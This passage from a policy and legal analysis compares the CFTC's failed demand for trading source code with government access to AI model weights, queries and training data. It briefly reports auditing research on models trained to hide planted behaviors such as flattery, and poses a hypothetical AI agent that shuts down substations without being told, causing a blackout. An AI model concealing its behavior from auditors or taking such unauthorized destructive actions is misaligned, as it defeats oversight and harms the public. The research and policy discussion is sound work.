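Under the order's terms, a developer can decline to take part without penalty, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until July 1. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concluded that the program was voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached much the same view in June.

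The two events are good evidence that the government can delay a release, but weaker evidence that it punishes developers for withholding access. The stated concern about Anthropic's models was that they were dangerous, and OpenAI had already shown the government what its models could do. Still, a company that has watched a rival lose its products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to agree to tests.

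The legal basis for such pressure is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export rules a strained fit for restricting AI models, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for weights. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the executive order cites no statute that would permit compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would stop any attempt at it. A developer might therefore win a lawsuit, but a victory months later would not restore the sales it had lost.

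Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would make that procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model on those grounds. The developer would first get notice and a chance to respond, unless the danger was too urgent. It could also seek a hearing and later go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The government would have more power to stop a model than it has now, but would be less able to get access by threatening to use other laws.

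The table sets out the terms of each power as of early December 2026.

| Power | What it covers | Who decides | Can the developer object first? | Who holds the material | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (bill) | Code, training data, weights | Energy Secretary | No procedure | Not specified | No deployment; at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, verification organizations (bill) | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary; weights not named | Licensed private organization | No procedure, but developer can set security terms | Developer; organization keeps supporting materials | Up to $1 million a day |
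| FRONTIER Act, government (bill) | Unredacted assessment report and supporting materials | Under Secretary or Attorney General | Only if the Attorney General seeks an injunction | Developer and organization; officials get access | Injunction; no listed fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 74(13) | Source code of high-risk systems | National authority, after other checks | Probably, unless urgent | Authority, until no longer needed | National fines, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
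| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, query access, source code; weights not named | European Commission | Probably, unless urgent; always before a fine | Commission or its experts, until no longer needed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US voluntary testing | Unreleased models; transfer of weights unclear | Developer and agency, by agreement | Yes, by declining | Not public | None on paper; possible pressure over release |

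## How far the comparison holds

The CFTC's failure to get trading code without a subpoena is weak evidence that a similar demand for AI models would fail. It is a single case, and an election did much to decide it. The European Union has since given its regulators powers over AI models that do not depend on a subpoena. Whether a demand for AI models without a subpoena should fail is a harder question. It depends on how closely AI models resemble trading code in the respects that mattered in 2016.

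### Earlier uses of the comparison

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison between the source code dispute and government access to AI models. People have cited Regulation AT in debates about AI, but for other lessons. When CFTC staff asked for comments on AI in 2024, FIA and the exchange operators CME and ICE called Regulation AT "a comparable matter" in a letter that does not mention source code. They meant that the agency had spent considerable resources trying to define automated trading before it gave up, and would have the same trouble defining AI.

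Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal in 2020, discussed the original plan at a 2025 forum on AI. He recalled that it would have licensed algorithmic traders and imposed controls even on programmers, according to *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*, a blog post by Norm AI, which sells compliance software. The post connects this history to the question of whose intent matters when a system produces an outcome by itself, but it does not discuss access to code.

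*AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) compares the two fields more generally and argues that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems may be better than the EU's existing rules for trading algorithms. The CFTC may soon have to consider the connection itself, because its chairman, Michael Selig, has indicated that it may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice (Risk.net, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*).

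### Code and weights

People write trading source code, so a CFTC examiner who obtained a firm's code could have read and understood it, though this might have taken weeks. A large model's weights are billions of numbers, and looking at them reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. To find out, an examiner has to run the model or study its internal activity with special tools.

The contrast was already incomplete in 2016. Azzutti dates the use of machine learning in published trading research to about 2000, and the use of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, to about 2010. The CFTC's revised definition of source code included the parameters that firms fed into their systems, so its staff might have received some numbers that nobody could interpret by reading them.

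Researchers who study outside testing distinguish several levels of access to a model. The table follows the scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses largely the same scheme.

| Level of access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (query access) | Outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | How the model behaves in chosen tests |
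| Gray-box | Some internal activity, and the probabilities behind each output | How close the model came to a different answer, and which attacks get past its safeguards |
| White-box | Weights, architecture and all internal activity | How the model reaches its answers, as far as current tools allow |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, documents | How the developer built the model and what it knew |

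The terms for levels of access to AI models are not settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to describe a business that uses another company's model and has the logs and instructions but none of the internals. FIA's complaint about definitions has some merit here, because a law that gave an agency "gray-box access" without defining it would repeat the mistake of the CFTC's 2015 draft, which left source code undefined.

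*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* identifies two serious limits of ordinary query access. A model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and query caps can leave testers with too few results to draw reliable conclusions. A developer can remove both limits without giving up its weights by raising the cap and supplying a version without safeguards.

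Deeper access also does not guarantee better findings. *AuditBench* (2026) reports tests of an AI investigator on models trained to have a hidden behavior, such as flattery or self-promotion, and then trained not to disclose it. The investigator had ten guesses at the behavior. It did best with tools that queried the model in a structured way. Tools that read the model's internal activity raised its success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models but made little difference on another. Even at their best, they did worse than the leading query tools.

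These were planted behaviors, and the tools for reading internal activity may improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that internal access will matter more as testers reach the limits of queries. An agency that holds the weights can also run every query test. But the CFTC could not have read the code without obtaining it in some form, whereas an AI agency can do much of its work while the weights stay with the developer. The case for demanding weights is therefore weaker than the case for demanding trading code.

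### What a thief would get

Stolen trading code mainly hurts the firm that owns it, and the firm can limit the damage by changing its strategy. Stolen weights give the thief a working model that can be retrained to stop refusing requests. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warns that once people can download a model, they can share it worldwide and nobody can take it back. That warning is about deliberate release, but a thief who posted the weights online would have the same effect. Running a large model requires expensive hardware, so the most likely thieves are governments and well-funded criminals.

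The developer would also lose its main legal protection. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explained that weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human authorship that copyright requires. Trade secret law is often the only protection left, and it stops applying once the secret becomes public. A trading firm whose code leaked would still hold the copyright in what its programmers wrote, though copyright would not stop a rival from using the underlying strategy.

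Giancarlo's security objection is therefore stronger for weights than it was for code. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing advanced models and otherwise favors strict regulation, accepts part of the objection by requiring a regulator to have secure information systems and vetted staff, among other things, before licensing begins. Query access also carries some risk, because a rival can use a model's outputs to train a cheaper imitation. An agency can control that risk by limiting who sends queries and who keeps the answers.

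The objection does not apply to a model whose weights the developer has already published. An agency can download the model like anyone else, and would need legal powers only to get the training data, the logs and the developer's internal tests.

### Before and after release

Some CFTC officials thought subpoenas were a poor tool for routine oversight. In 2016 Petal Walker, chief counsel to Commissioner Bowen, described them as more of a short-term bandage than a long-term solution, according to WatersTechnology's *Reg AT Grabs Spotlight at North American BST Summit 2016*. That view was hard to defend for trading code. Regulation AT left firms to test their own systems before using them, and CFTC staff would have read the code mainly after something had gone wrong, when subpoenas work reasonably well.

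Governments want to test AI models before release, when there is no incident to investigate. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency could still issue a subpoena, because it does not have to suspect an offense. In practice, though, the agency would have to approve and serve a new demand for every important model, and a developer that contested the demand could launch the model before a judge ruled.

Licensing avoids this problem because delay hurts the company that wants to sell. *Certified Safe* models its plan on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a large model. It would then agree with the regulator on the requirements the model must meet and the experiments that would prove it meets them, and it could release the model only after passing. The regulator would not need a subpoena, because a company that withheld the evidence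 would not get its license.

The history of drug licensing suggests that regulators need enough time as well as access. The US Food and Drug Administration gained the power to block unsafe new drugs in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The agency had only 60 days to block a drug until Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. Software tests are faster than clinical trials, but the 30-day maximum in the White House's June 2026 order still leaves little time to follow up a surprising result.

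The comparison helps AI regulators most on timing, because they need regular access and the CFTC never convincingly showed that it did. That need does not justify routinely collecting weights, though, because most tests before release require only querying the model.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

Trading firms mostly complained about due process. AI developers have also begun to make a property claim under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property.

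Pesticide makers had to send test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a product, and the agency used one company's data when it considered applications from rivals. Whether the Court found a taking depended on what protection the statute guaranteed when the company sent the data. Between 1972 and 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the statute guaranteed their protection, so a company could claim a taking if the EPA disclosed that data or used it for a rival. There was no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, the statute set out how the agency could use the data, and a company that applied anyway had accepted those terms. Even where there was a taking, the government could still use or disclose the data if it paid compensation.

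Courts normally weigh how much value a rule destroys, whether it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it is. Musser found only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court had struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was invalid.

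In both cases the government proposed to publish secrets or to use them to benefit the owner's competitors. A regulator that examines a model in confidence does neither. The developer keeps its secret and nearly all of the secret's value, so a claim that the inspection itself is a taking would probably fail. A leak would destroy that value, but a court might treat it as negligence rather than a taking, which is another reason to prevent leaks instead of relying on compensation.

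Express promises of secrecy also matter under *Monsanto*, because the Court held that the general federal law against disclosing trade secrets did not amount to one. The CFTC's 2016 draft expressly protected source code, but S. 2938, the Senate testing bill, does not expressly protect weights, so a developer might have a weaker constitutional claim than a trading firm would have had. Musser advises regulators to consider withholding promises of secrecy so that they remain free to publish later. That advice may suit safety data, but it makes little sense for weights, which a regulator has no good reason to publish.

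Much of what regulators want may not be a trade secret. Chan (2024) argued in a *Columbia Law Review* note that algorithms qualify but that training data, performance statistics and descriptions of a program's methods do not. A lawsuit in California now tests part of that view.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Loring's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not explained what set its own data apart. OpenAI and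 Anthropic had already posted their summaries.

xAI has a better point about timing. The law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought this could strengthen the claim that xAI reasonably expected secrecy. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. It had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

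The courts have decided only that xAI did not qualify for emergency relief. A final victory for the company would threaten laws that require publication but would settle little about confidential inspection. If xAI lost, regulators still would not gain a right to model weights, because AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose them.

### What the companies want

Trading firms almost unanimously opposed the source code provision. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Chief Counsel Petal Walker Discusses Reg AT's Source Code Proposal* estimated that 90 to 95 percent of the rule had at least a fair amount of support, but described the source code provision as "universally criticized". That description overlooks the advocacy groups that wanted the CFTC to have access. FIA reported that lawmakers of both parties shared the firms' concern.

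Leading AI developers have been more willing to let the government examine their products. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic as public supporters of requiring a regulator's approval for advanced models. Both companies have let NIST test models before release. In October 2026, Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc 2026). But developers do not all agree, and xAI went to court over a summary that its rivals had simply published.

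The contrast with the trading firms is smaller than it seems. The firms also accepted much of Regulation AT, including the idea of testing, and objected most strongly to handing over their source code, their most valuable secret. An AI developer can likewise support government tests without agreeing to hand over its weights. Anthropic's proposal would also put a judge between the company and the state, as the trading firms wanted. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside access to models still depends on the developer's discretion and rarely goes beyond queries. A law that forced developers to hand over weights could unite them in opposition, much as the source code clause united the trading firms.

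A disaster could weaken that resistance. Berkovitz told the 2025 forum that laws that anticipate problems are very difficult to pass, but "after a crisis, there's motivation". The flash crash helped the CFTC in this way, but the agency did not issue its proposal until more than five years later, when much of the urgency had gone.

### One incident, three procedures

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, to schedule repairs. The agent shuts down four substations without being told to, and a city loses power for nine hours. The model runs on its developer's servers. A federal agency wants to know why the agent did this, whether it would do it again, and whether the developer had seen similar behavior in its tests.

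The agency starts with very little access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. Such an investigator can observe a model's behavior but needs the owner's cooperation to go further. The evidence is also split between the electricity company, which has the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, and the developer, which has the weights and the earlier test results. A law that covered only one of them would miss part of the evidence.

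A rule like the CFTC's 2015 draft would require both companies to keep this material and would let the agency's staff ask for all of it the next morning. The developer would have no procedure for objecting first. It could refuse and argue from *Patel* that it deserved a neutral review before complying, but it would risk a penalty if it lost. The agency would learn the most this way, and soonest. With the weights, the log, suitable hardware and the developer's software, it could replay the night hundreds of times to allow for a model responding differently to the same input. It could also change one instruction at a time to find out which ones mattered. But it would hold a copy of the weights from the first day, even if the log alone would have explained the blackout.

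A special call like the one proposed in 2016 would require a vote by the agency's leaders. Staff would have to tell the leaders what they wanted to see, and the leaders could exclude the model's weights or require staff to examine them at the developer's offices. The developer could write to the leaders, but they would not have to answer, and it could not take its objections to a judge before the deadline to comply. The agency could learn almost as much as it would through inspection on request, perhaps a week later. Unless the law forbade it, enforcement lawyers could then search the same test results for evidence against the developer.

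A subpoena from an agency organized like the CFTC would need a vote too, but the developer could take its objections to a judge before complying. The developer would have little hope of withholding test results about unauthorized actions, but a better argument for withholding the weights. It could offer to run the model for the investigators and argue that another copy would add a lot of risk and little information. The judge might still enforce the demand, but could forbid copying or require the investigators to work on the developer's premises. More likely, the two sides would agree on such terms before a hearing. The agency would get the log and the test results fairly quickly, but it would get the weights late, under conditions, or not at all.

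Subpoenas are less suited to AI models than to trading code. They traditionally compel people to testify and to hand over things that already exist, such as source code, which a regulator can read as soon as it has a copy. Query access is closer to a service, because somebody has to keep the old version of the model running and recreate the conditions of the incident. A court might not read a subpoena for records as requiring this. If the developer refused to cooperate, the agency would then have to demand the weights, the most dangerous material to copy, to run tests that needed only queries. By then, the developer might also have replaced the model and deleted the old version. Congress could fix both problems by requiring developers to preserve any version involved in a serious incident and to run it for investigators, while keeping the right to object in court first.
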